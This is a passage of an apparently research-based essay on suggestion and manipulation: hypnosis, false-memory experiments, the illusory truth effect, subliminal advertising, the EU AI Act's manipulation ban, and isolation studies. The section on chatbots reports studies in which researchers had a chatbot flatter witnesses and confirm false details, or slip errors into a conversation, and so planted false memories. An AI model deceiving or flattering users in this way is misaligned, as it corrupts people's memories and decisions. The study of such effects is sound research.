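People can also fight the urge once they notice it. One of the 17 realised during the day that he was smoothing his hair whenever he heard the word. He then tried to stop himself, which he called "a challenge". Sheehan and Orne found that people who became aware of the suggestion typically tried to resist it and often succeeded, sometimes in front of the hypnotist.

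### Crimes blamed on hypnosis

Court cases could in principle show more than any laboratory experiment, because volunteers know that they are in an experiment. In Denmark in 1951, Palle Hardrup killed two men while robbing a bank. He had robbed a bank before and given the money to a former cellmate, who had hypnotised him. According to the psychiatrist P. J. Reiter, who studied the case, Hardrup had robbed the bank because of a posthypnotic suggestion.

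Orne thought the rest of their history could explain the crime. The two men had long been close and shared a delusional plan to save Denmark from communism and make Hardrup its benevolent dictator. The cellmate presented the robberies as a way to fund the plan. He had also chosen Hardrup's wife, and Hardrup persuaded her to have sex with the cellmate the day before the wedding. A man who let someone else control his life that much might well rob a bank for him without hypnosis. The court convicted the cellmate as an accomplice, found that Hardrup had been insane, and declined to rule on whether hypnosis caused the robbery.

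Another case, from Germany in the 1920s, is harder to explain without hypnosis. A shy young schoolteacher gave a neighbour money over five years and made exaggerated insurance claims for him. He also shot himself in the left arm, allegedly because the neighbour had told him to under hypnosis, as a test of the neighbour's power. The teacher experienced the shooting as an accident. Orne found no fully convincing motive for it other than the suggestion. But the evidence is largely what the teacher remembered when a doctor, Kroner, hypnotised him again, and people often make up memories under hypnosis without knowing it.

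Anyone can learn to hypnotise a responsive person from a book, and plenty of dishonest people have done so. Orne argued that if hypnosis could make strangers commit crimes, the courts should have seen many such cases. He found only three that researchers had documented fairly well, and in all of them the hypnotist and the subject had a long and intense relationship.

The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a successful hypnotist might leave a victim with no memory of it. The schoolteacher suspected hypnosis only after his arrest, when a prison warden mentioned that the neighbour had been boasting about it. Still, if hypnotists could also control strangers, it would be odd that only those who controlled friends had been caught.

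Hypnosis may still make some acts easier by providing an excuse. Orne once saw a counsellor at a boys' camp hypnotise a kitchen worker and suggest that he interrupt the director's Sunday service to tell him his moustache looked atrocious. The worker did it with great confidence, and probably enjoyed it. Orne compared hypnosis in such cases to having a few drinks, which people use to justify things they half wanted to do anyway. A hypnotist who believes he controls another person may also ask for things he would not otherwise dare to.

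## Planting false beliefs and memories by suggestion

Mercier's butcher, who takes a child for a sheep, would be acting on a false belief rather than obeying an order he disliked. Anyone who could plant such beliefs would not need to overpower a person's will. Experimenters have planted a belief about as strange, but only in a few people and for part of a single session. They have had more success planting false beliefs about ordinary events in people's pasts.

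Believing that an event happened is different from remembering it. Most people believe they were vaccinated as babies but don't remember it. Conversely, some adults can picture Santa Claus coming down the chimney although they know he never did. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) used both examples to explain the difference to volunteers. Much of the disagreement about how easily people form false memories comes from researchers using different criteria for what counts as a memory rather than a belief.

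### A stranger in the mirror

Some people with dementia believe that their reflection is somebody else. Connors, Barnier and colleagues (2014), in *Using hypnosis to disrupt face processing*, tried to recreate this delusion in healthy students, who have none of the other symptoms that make patients hard to study. From 439 students they selected 22 who were highly hypnotisable and 20 who scored low. After a hypnotic induction, the hypnotist uncovered a mirror on the wall. The hypnotist told half of each group that they would see a person in it they could not recognise, and the other half that every face would look unfamiliar.

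Of the 22 highly hypnotisable students, 14 said the person in the mirror was someone else, and ten of those said they had never seen this person before. None of the 20 low scorers did. The first suggestion worked on nine of eleven students and the second on five of eleven, a difference that could be due to chance. One student said afterwards, "I was looking at someone in there but I couldn't register who it was."

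The hypnotist then gave them more and more reasons to doubt it. The students looked at a photograph of themselves, at the mirror again, at live video of their own face and at a small hand-held mirror. Finally the hypnotist stood beside them so that both reflections were visible. Four students did not recognise themselves in any of the tests. Others worked out that the face was theirs because they recognised the room in the video or knew that they were holding the mirror. One changed her mind only when the hypnotist appeared next to her. She still didn't feel that the face was hers, but she reasoned that "logically it had to be me".

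These tests were fairly gentle. Earlier experiments by members of the same team challenged the delusion directly. Some people insisted that the reflection was a stranger and treated it as another person, while others gave up the belief. Participants' general knowledge stayed intact throughout. In the 2014 experiment, all the students could say what a mirror was, and when the hypnotist held up a ball that they could see only in the mirror, they reached for the ball rather than its reflection.

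The hypnotist easily ended the experiment by telling the students that everything was back to normal, then asking them to look in the mirror once more and checking that they recognised themselves. Under the suggestion, two students had also scored only 10 and 14 out of 30 at picking out famous faces from pairs of photographs, about what guessing would give. After the hypnotist cancelled the suggestion, they scored 30 and 28.

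The 14 students who accepted the delusion were about 3% of everyone screened, although the true share could be higher because the researchers did not test them all. The belief was also weaker than the students' words suggest. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 22 rated how far they had believed they were looking at a stranger at an average of 4.7 for the first suggestion and 3.5 for the second. Connors and colleagues report that most people in their earlier experiments needed hypnosis to experience the delusion, so an induction may matter more here than it does for the suggestion that an arm is heavy.

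### Lost in the mall

Suggestion can plant a false memory of an ordinary event without hypnosis. In 1995 the American psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 students a booklet of four stories from their childhood. A parent or older sibling had supplied three of them. Loftus and Pickrell had made up the fourth, in which the student, aged about five, got lost in a shopping mall, cried, and found the family again with an elderly woman's help. They used details from the relative, such as where the family shopped, to make the story convincing. The students wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the stories in two interviews over the following weeks. By the end, six of the 24 reported at least a partial memory of getting lost.

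Critics objected that the sample was tiny and that Loftus and Pickrell had not defined a partial memory. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people and published their definitions in advance (*Lost in the mall again*, 2023). Their interviewers were friendly but persistent, and used prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". The researchers classed 35% of participants as having a false memory.

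*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes one account of how suggestion can plant a false memory. The person has to find the event plausible, build a story or mental picture of it, and then mistake that picture for a memory. Repeated interviews give people more chances to imagine the event and more time to forget where the idea came from. In a 1995 experiment, 51 students heard about an invented childhood mishap, such as spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody said they remembered it in the first interview, but about a quarter did by the third.

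Researchers have also planted memories with doctored photographs. In 2002, Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 students pictures of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon, though none had ever ridden in one. After three interviews, four had a clear memory of the ride and six a partial one.

In 2017 Scoboria and colleagues used a single standard to re-code reports from 423 people in eight such experiments. They found false memories in 30.4%, and a further 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not remember it. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when experimenters used personal details, asked people to imagine the event and did not show a photograph of it.

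### Why the rates differ so much

In a 2015 experiment, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported a far higher rate of false memories, and for a more serious event. They falsely told some of their 60 students that they had committed a theft or an assault between the ages of 11 and 14 and had contact with the police. The interviewers used methods known to produce false confessions. They claimed to have solid evidence, left long silences, applied social pressure and asked students to picture the scene. By the third interview, 70% of the students accused of a crime appeared to have a detailed false memory of it.

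When Wade and colleagues re-coded the same interviews, they found false memories in only 26% to 30% of the students. Drouin and colleagues write that the original count had not separated students who remembered the crime from those who had only accepted that it happened, speculated about it or imagined it. Even the lower figure is striking, because the students had good reason to reject the story.

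The Irish replication shows how much the definition matters, because the researchers counted the same 123 people in several ways.

| Who counts as having a false memory | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Coders judged that the person substantially remembered the event | 8% |
| Coders found any element of memory, however small | 35% |
| The person said that they remembered it | 14% |
| The person said that they remembered it or believed it had happened | 66% |

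Suppose a participant says, "We used to go to that shop a lot, and I suppose my mother would have been upset." Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, this counts as speculation, not as a memory. If the participant also hazily recalls an old woman's coat, the remark counts as a partial memory. Coders can easily disagree about such remarks, and agreement between the study's coders was only moderate (0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

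Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin re-examined the cases of the 43 people whom the coders had classed as having false memories and suggested the true rate might be as low as 4%. They checked for six details of the planted story, including getting lost, crying and the elderly woman. Even those classed as having full memories clearly recalled only 2.7 of the six on average. About half of the 43 also described a similar experience that might have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else.

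This last objection is serious. Murphy and colleagues had to exclude 63 people at the start, about a third of everyone who began the study, because their relatives thought they might really have got lost in a shopping centre as children. A parent could easily forget something so common.

Wade, Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that people reconstruct their memories. Real childhood memories also leave out details and borrow from other events, so a false memory containing fragments of a real one is still false. Murphy and her colleague Ciara Greene added that the six details were a poor checklist, since one of them was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory had mentioned.

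The two sides had argued over a similar figure before. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, estimated that these methods gave 47% of people some experience of remembering, but only 15% a full memory. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the true figure is higher and rises with each interview, and that even 15% would be a serious problem. Most of the evidence suggests that about 4% to 20% of people form a full, confident memory of a whole invented event, while far more simply accept the story.

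### Hypnosis and recovered memories

Therapists have used hypnosis to look for memories of childhood trauma that they believe a patient has repressed. *False memories in forensic psychology* lists hypnosis alongside guided imagery, group therapy and reincarnation therapy, in treatment that can continue for weeks or years. A trusted therapist expects a memory, asks for it repeatedly and encourages the patient to imagine it, and these same conditions make memory planting work in the laboratory. Some police investigators have also hypnotised witnesses and victims.

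There is little evidence that hypnosis makes memory more accurate. Leo, Bruno and Proietti (2025), in *Remembering what did not happen*, found several experiments in which hypnotised people recalled more pictures or words, and at least as many in which they did not. Where recall improved, the cause may have been repeated attempts to remember rather than hypnosis. The evidence for age regression, in which a hypnotist takes someone "back" to childhood, is mostly anecdotal, and usually nobody can check whether the recovered scene took place.

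Hypnosis can also make people more confident in their memories, including false ones. This is a large part of why courts distrust testimony obtained under hypnosis. A witness who was unsure before a session may afterwards sincerely describe a mistake as fact. Some researchers think these errors come from being highly hypnotisable, whether or not the person is hypnotised, but others disagree. Warning people beforehand may reduce the errors a little.

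A court can't rely on jurors to notice such errors. Murphy and colleagues gave 1,006 mock jurors written accounts of the invented shopping trip. The jurors judged that the person was describing a real memory 39% of the time, while the people who gave the accounts had said so only 14% of the time. In *Do False Memories Look Real?* (Shaw, 2020), people watched videos of someone describing one true memory and one false one. They were no better than chance at identifying the false memories, including those of committing a crime.

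None of this means that a particular person's memory of abuse is false. Drouin and colleagues point out that memories of real abuse can also be fragmentary or hard to place in time, so missing details do not establish whether a memory is true or false.

### Chatbots that mislead witnesses

Chatbots can ask leading questions too. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of a shop robbery. Some of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

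One group answered the questions on a form, and another answered a chatbot that only read them out. A third group talked to a chatbot that was introduced as a police system and used a large language model to respond. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted that there had been a car, it congratulated them and explained how useful the footage of the vehicle would be. A control group went straight to the memory test.

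| Group | False details remembered at once | False details remembered a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot reading a script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people. On average, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot falsely remembered 1.8 of the five, and they were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group was in theirs. A week later, the gap between the two groups had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group was making more mistakes by then.

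Most of the extra effect probably came from praise and confirmation, since the chatbot that only read out the questions did not plant significantly more false memories than the form. A human detective who told witnesses that their wrong answers were correct might have planted just as many, but the experiment had no human interviewer.

Some of the same researchers also tested a chatbot that inserted errors into an ordinary discussion (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*). They had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The people who talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a much smaller effect. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight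 misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this effect was not statistically significant, although the study's abstract counts it as an increase. Each group had only 36 people, who had no personal stake in the articles and were tested immediately afterwards.

Pictures can have a similar effect. In another 2025 experiment, described by the MIT Media Lab, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same ones or versions that AI had altered. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from altered photographs had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again.

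A chatbot that adds no false details can help memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had mock witnesses give a short first account to a chatbot, to a person or to nobody. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled 57 correct details on average, compared with 38 for the group that had given no first account. The two groups did not differ significantly in errors. The chatbot did about as well as the human interviewer.

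A false detail in someone's memory may not change what they decide. In *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, Xie (2026) re-analysed data from 275 mock jurors who had discussed a trial with two computer-controlled jurors, some of whose remarks were false. False details that favoured the prosecution had a clearer effect on what participants remembered of the trial than on their views of guilt or the complainant's credibility.

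### How firmly a planted memory holds

Suggestion plants vivid false memories in a minority of people, but it can plant a false belief, without any memory of the event, in a majority. The belief may be more useful to a manipulator. Greene and colleagues cite strong evidence that people act on what they believe happened, whether or not they remember it. In other experiments, people who came to believe a certain food had once made them ill were less willing to eat it.

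The experimenter can choose the event, though it usually has to be something that could have happened. People largely supply the details themselves, so the experimenter has less control over those. Other methods, such as asking people to imagine an event without telling them a relative said it happened, raise belief only slightly, and people still think the event probably did not happen.

Hardly any of these experiments tested resistance, because the participants thought the story came from a parent and had no reason to suspect a trick. About one in six in the Irish study later said that they had definitely or probably gone along with the interviewer. Pressure made false memories more common in an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues, described by Greene and colleagues. When interviewers were merely friendly, 27% of people formed false memories, compared with 56% when interviewers urged people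 to try harder, guided their imagination and praised every detail.

Planted memories can last for months or years if nobody corrects them, but most people abandon them once they learn the truth. Before the Irish researchers admitted that they had invented the story, 52% of people believed it without remembering it. Soon afterwards, only 7% believed it at all. The share who said they remembered it fell from 14% to 11% immediately and to 6% three days later. By then only two people both remembered and believed it, and they seemed to be thinking of another occasion when they had got lost.

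Corrections do not always work so well. A year after Oeberst's experiment, about a quarter of participants still remembered or accepted the false event, although some of these events may have been real ones that their parents had forgotten. People can also keep a memory after they stop believing it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget could vividly picture his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him when he was a small child, and he could still picture it after she admitted she had made it up.

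## Repetition, subliminal messages and advertising

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Showing someone a claim twice can be enough, whereas planting a false memory usually takes a relative's help and several interviews. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* opens with a line from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, "Sixty-two thousand four hundred repetitions make one truth," but in experiments a single earlier exposure produces much of the effect.

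### Why a familiar claim feels true

Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported the illusory truth effect in the 1970s. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment, in which volunteers judged plausible statements in three sessions. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", although it is a rodent). Half of the statements in the later sessions were repeats. Volunteers rated the repeated statements as truer each time, and the ratings of false ones rose as much as those of true ones.

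The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in information. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and the reader notices the ease without thinking about where it came from. In everyday life true statements are often easier to process than false ones, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Ease also affects how people judge statements they haven't seen before, which they rate as truer if the font is readable or the speaker is easy to understand. The effect can reverse when people have learned to associate ease with falsehood.

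According to a newer theory, repetition also strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement. This would help explain why a paraphrase seems to work about as well as repeating the exact words.

### How large the effect is

In *The truth about the truth* (2010), Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues combined the early experiments on whether repetition makes statements seem truer. People's truth ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter. Repeated statements were rated 0.53 standard deviations truer than new ones.

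Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for an apparent lack of published small studies with weak results. That is about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 6 where ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7.

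Laboratory studies may overstate the effect of repetition outside the laboratory. Researchers usually choose obscure trivia, so that people have little besides repetition to judge by. The effect was 0.41 for such statements but only 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues suggest that people may read things that look like social media posts more warily.

In Hassan and Barber's two experiments, more than 80% of participants rated statements as truer when they had seen them more often. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, published in 2026, notes that the effect appears from early childhood onwards. But when researchers measured it twice in the same people, the two results hardly agreed. Hypnotisability is stable for decades, so a hypnotist can pick out responsive people in advance, which would be much harder for someone who relies on repetition.

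### Many repetitions

Hassan and Barber showed people little-known facts for four seconds at a time and asked how interesting each one was. Some facts appeared once and others many times, in random order. A week later the participants rated how true these facts and some new ones were on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen a week earlier | Average rating, first experiment (51 people) | Average rating, second experiment (57 people) |
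|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, seeing a fact once raised its rating by 0.62 points, and seeing it another 26 times added only 0.61 more. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which means that each doubling of exposures adds roughly the same amount, so going from ten to twenty would do about as much as going from one to two. But the ratings barely changed between nine exposures and 27, whereas a logarithmic curve would keep rising. The rating scale also ends at 6, so the curve could not continue to Huxley's 62,400 repetitions.

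Repetition can also backfire when people notice it. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, in which the claim that microcredits reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. More repetitions made the claim more believable, but also made readers suspect the founder was trying to persuade them. They trusted him less, which brought their belief in the claim back down.

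Similarly, people come to like a neutral, unfamiliar thing more after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. A meta-analysis cited by Hassan and Barber found that liking rises until about 62 exposures and then declines. Liking for advertisements peaks much sooner, at around ten exposures.

### Implausible claims, warnings and delay

Repetition can increase people's belief in a statement even when it contradicts what they already know. This has happened with the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the same effect on a subject people care about. Paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the effect.

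The evidence on absurd claims is mixed. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which repetition raised truth ratings even for statements like "The earth is a perfect square", while Ye and colleagues conclude that it does not reliably do so for extremely implausible ones. A higher rating also doesn't mean that someone believes the statement. A person who goes from certain to nearly certain that the earth isn't square has shown the effect but would still never act on the claim.

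General warnings that some statements may be false made no clear difference in the pooled data. Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first encountered it worked much better, cutting the effect to 0.10. This protection seems to fade after about two days.

Telling people that a particular statement was false could reverse the effect, so that they rated it as less true than a new one. Corrections given at the end of the first session reversed it most strongly, but Ye and colleagues had only seven results for corrections given then. In one experiment, labelling a headline as disputed by fact-checkers did little, while labelling it "false" removed the effect.

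The effect lasts for weeks at least. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found it when they tested people immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. In the pooled data, the effect size was 0.46 when people were tested immediately and 0.25 after more than a week. But those figures come from different studies, and the decline was not clear once Ye and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies.

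### Messages nobody notices

Repetition works on people who can see what they are reading. A subliminal message is too brief, too faint or too well masked by something else for its audience to perceive consciously. If such messages could control people, nobody would have the chance to become suspicious the way the readers of the microcredit interview did.

Subliminal advertising became famous in 1957, when James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed hidden messages during films at a New Jersey cinema. He said the messages told the audience to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola, and that sales of both had gone up. The announcement alarmed the public. Vicary later admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and people now generally regard the experiment as a hoax.

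Companies have sold audio tapes with hidden messages that would supposedly improve the listener's memory or self-esteem. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested such tapes in 1991 and gave some people tapes with the wrong label. After several weeks, the hidden messages had not produced the benefits the makers claimed, but many people believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. A label may similarly have helped women with hot flashes who listened to white noise presented as "hypnosis".

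In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues found a narrower effect in the laboratory. They flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, too briefly for people to notice, then asked them to choose a drink. The hidden name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were already thirsty.

This is good evidence that an unseen word can influence a choice between similar drinks, which is far less than Vicary had claimed. The people it affected already wanted a drink and had nothing to lose by choosing one brand over another. It also doesn't show that hiding a message makes it stronger. Ye and colleagues found a somewhat larger illusory truth effect when people had more than five seconds to look at a statement, although the difference was less clear in one of their checks.

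### What television advertising achieves

Advertisers have little reason to hide their messages when they can buy airtime and repeat them openly. Economists measure how well this works with the advertising elasticity of sales:

elasticity = percentage change in sales ÷ percentage change in advertising

An invented brand sells a million packets a year, spends $50,000 on television advertising and has an advertising elasticity of 0.02. If it spends 10% more on advertising, sales rise by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2%, or 2,000 packets. At a profit of $1 a packet before advertising costs, the company earns an extra $2,000 but spends an extra $5,000. Its return on the extra spending is (2,000 − 5,000) ÷ 5,000, or −60%.

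The same company might still gain from advertising overall. Suppose it would sell 60,000 fewer packets if it stopped advertising altogether. Its original $50,000 then brings in $60,000, a return of 20%. The budget as a whole can make money while the last part loses money, because the first advertisements raise sales more than the later ones.

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the sales elasticities and returns of television advertising for 288 brands in many product categories. The elasticities were much smaller than earlier research had reported, and a sizeable share were negative or not statistically different from zero. Shapiro and colleagues concluded that too little data, measurement error and their choice of statistical model could not explain these results. More than 80% of the brands lost money on the last part of their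 spending, and only a third made money on their television advertising as a whole.

Advertising that loses money can still change what many people buy. A $5 million campaign that brings in $4 million of profit, before subtracting the cost of the advertising, is a bad investment, but it has still led to a lot of extra sales. The low elasticities do suggest that advertisers have limited control over buyers. These companies had every incentive to find messages that worked, could repeat them as often as they could afford, and were mostly asking people to do something easy, yet a modest increase in advertising typically moved sales very little. But television sends everyone the same message and cannot answer a viewer's objections, so these results are a poor guide to what a persuasive conversation can do.

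### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains the first of the Act's prohibitions and concerns manipulation. An early draft covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort a person's behaviour. The final wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II* reproduces, also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it applies whether distortion is the objective or just the effect.

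According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
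4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The non-binding guidelines give examples of each technique. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and speech masked by other sounds. A manipulative system might play background sounds that make people anxious, and a deceptive one might imitate a relative's voice to run a scam. A system can be manipulative without anyone intending it, since it may learn manipulation from its training data. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

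*Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that common and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The Commission would also allow a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques, provided that users know about them and freely choose them, though the experiment with the self-help tapes gives reason to doubt that such a program would work. EU media law separately bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

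The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025. Sources differ on when authorities could start enforcing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025, while the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* gives 2 August 2026. A year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action over any prohibited practice.

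The EU's AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that they concerned safety, security, training data and copyright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The regulation's stated reasons for changing Article 5 do not mention manipulation.

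The AI Act lists subliminal techniques first, although they have the weakest evidence behind them. An AI system that flashed the name of an iced tea at thirsty people would be using a subliminal technique, but it would not cause them significant harm. In *Regulating the Unseen*, Denemark (2025) criticises "significant harm" as ambiguous and counts deepfakes, targeted messages and networks of automated accounts as subliminal methods. But people can see all of these, so the Act's wording on manipulation and deception fits them better.

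The ban's wording on deception also fits the evidence on repetition and false memories better than the word "subliminal" does. If a chatbot kept repeating a false claim, or praised witnesses for wrong answers, users could see its messages. Regulators would still have to show that it appreciably impaired people's decisions, and the guidelines exclude minor influence. Regulators do consider the number of people affected when they judge how serious the harm is, but a system that slightly influenced millions of people could do a lot of harm in total and still escape the ban because it had not appreciably impaired anyone's decisions.

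## Isolation, captivity and group pressure

A jailer can shut out most of the sights and sounds that a television advertiser has to compete with. During the Korean War (1950–53), captured Americans made films confessing to the use of biological and chemical weapons, and wrote letters home praising their captors. Many people in the West concluded that Communists could remake a person's mind by controlling everything around it. Edward Hunter, an American journalist who also worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), popularised the word "brainwashing" for this. *Society of the Psyop, Part 2* (Paglen, 2024) quotes a 1953 speech in which Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, said that the victim's brain becomes "a phonograph playing a disc put on its spindle by an outside genius".

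Psychologists tested the idea on volunteers, who could leave when they liked, and the CIA tested it on people who often did not know they were part of an experiment. The prisoners' behaviour is better evidence than either set of experiments, because their captors had months or years to influence them and the prisoners could not choose to leave.

### Volunteers paid to do nothing

The psychologist Donald Hebb ran the first well-known isolation experiments at McGill University in Montreal, starting in 1951. According to Canada's History, he offered to do the research at a meeting that CIA representatives attended, and three months later received a secret grant from Canada's Defence Research Board. Hebb later recalled that the Communists seemed to be "producing some peculiar changes of attitude", and that isolation was one possible cause.

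Hebb's team paid students to lie on a soft bed in a small cubicle for as long as they were willing to stay. The students wore frosted goggles that let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. They heard only the hum of a fan. They saw vivid images, had trouble concentrating and did worse on mental tests. Hebb concluded that "the personality can be badly deformed simply by modifying the perceptual environment".

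Isolation also made people more eager to hear dull recordings. Hebb's student W. H. Bexton let eight volunteers ask for recordings such as part of a stock market report and the chorus of "Home on the Range" played eight times over. The four who had heard the recordings before going into the cubicle asked for them nine times in all, while the four who first heard them inside asked 53 times. A review in *The Manipulation of Human Behavior* (Biderman and Zimmer, 1961), a book that the US Air Force sponsored, describes the experiment.

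Bexton then played recorded talks arguing that poltergeists and telekinesis are real, which most students at the university did not believe. Nine of the 14 isolated students asked to hear the talks again, compared with two of 17 controls, even though Bexton paid the controls extra for each repeat. Both groups became more inclined to believe in such things, the isolated students more so. Scott, Bexton and colleagues published this result in 1959, and it became the main evidence that isolation makes people easier to indoctrinate. But the isolated students had chosen to hear more of the talks, and repetition also raises belief in people who are not isolated.

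### A message played once

Suedfeld (1963), in *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change*, avoided this problem by playing his message only once. From 334 volunteers he picked 60 students with no strong feelings about Turks, and he told everyone that he was studying learning. Half spent about 24 hours in bed in a dark, nearly soundproof chamber, where they sucked liquid food through a tube and were forbidden to sit up. The other half spent the day in Princeton, mostly in the university library. Near the end, both groups lay in the dark and heard a talk that praised the Turks strongly and then criticised them slightly less strongly.

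Straight afterwards, the students rated Turks on a scale from 3 (most favourable) to 21. The isolated group had become 2.5 points more favourable since the start of the experiment, and the other group 0.33 points. The gap equals about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, which is large for a single short talk. Both groups remembered the same amount of the talk, so the isolated students had not simply paid closer attention.

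The size of the change depended on how the students thought. Suedfeld had used a writing test to sort them by whether they tended to see questions in simple terms or to weigh several points of view. Among the isolated students, the simplest thinkers moved 4.2 points and the most complex moved 1.0, a change small enough to be due to chance.

He also reviewed a 1961 experiment in which Gibby and Adams kept psychiatric patients in darkness and silence for four hours, then played them a 14-minute tape suggesting that they were more likeable and worthwhile than they thought. These patients' ratings of themselves rose more than those of patients who got only the tape, only the isolation, or neither.

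None of these people had much reason to resist. The students had no opinion about Turks to give up, and most patients would like to think better of themselves. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) reports a harder test, done for the US Army, on men who already held a view of Turks. The researchers randomly assigned 176 soldiers to spend up to four days alone in a dark, quiet cubicle, and more than a third asked to leave early. In the persuasion experiment, 45 isolated men and 64 controls could listen as often as they liked to a three-minute recording that contradicted their view.

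The isolated men asked for more replays, as the McGill students had, but their attitudes changed no more than the controls' did. The more intelligent isolated men even seemed more resistant to persuasion. Their subgroups changed by an average of 1.0 to 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 to 6.3 for similar men who were not isolated, though this pattern was not statistically reliable.

A less obvious technique worked better. Myers and colleagues asked soldiers to memorise pairs of words. For some, "Greeks" always came with pleasant words such as "beautiful" and "Armenians" with unpleasant ones such as "ugly", and for others the reverse. Among the men who did not guess the purpose, the isolated ones shifted their ratings of the two peoples more than the controls did. Isolated men who guessed it tended to resist. When the researchers tested everyone again after the isolation, the difference between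 isolated men and controls had disappeared.

Isolation seems to make people easier to persuade, mostly on subjects they don't care about and when they don't notice the attempt. The one experiment that retested people after their release found that the effect had disappeared.

### An emergency tray and a red button

The dramatic symptoms of isolation may come as much from what the experimenter leads people to expect as from sensory deprivation. Orne and Scheibe (1964) put 20 male students, one at a time, in an ordinary room for four hours. The room was well lit and had two comfortable chairs, a sandwich and a thermos of iced water, and the students could hear cars, footsteps and birdsong. They could walk about and pass the time adding up columns of numbers. The researchers split the students into two groups of ten and treated the groups differently only in ways that suggested what to expect.

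| | Students led to expect trouble | Comparison students |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | White coat; asked about fainting and dizzy spells | Business clothes; no medical questions |
| In the testing room | A tray of drugs and instruments labelled "Emergency Tray" | No tray |
| Way out | A red button labelled "Emergency Alarm" | Knocking on the window |
| Explanation | A study of a special kind of deprivation, with a doctor on hand | They were a control group for an isolation experiment |

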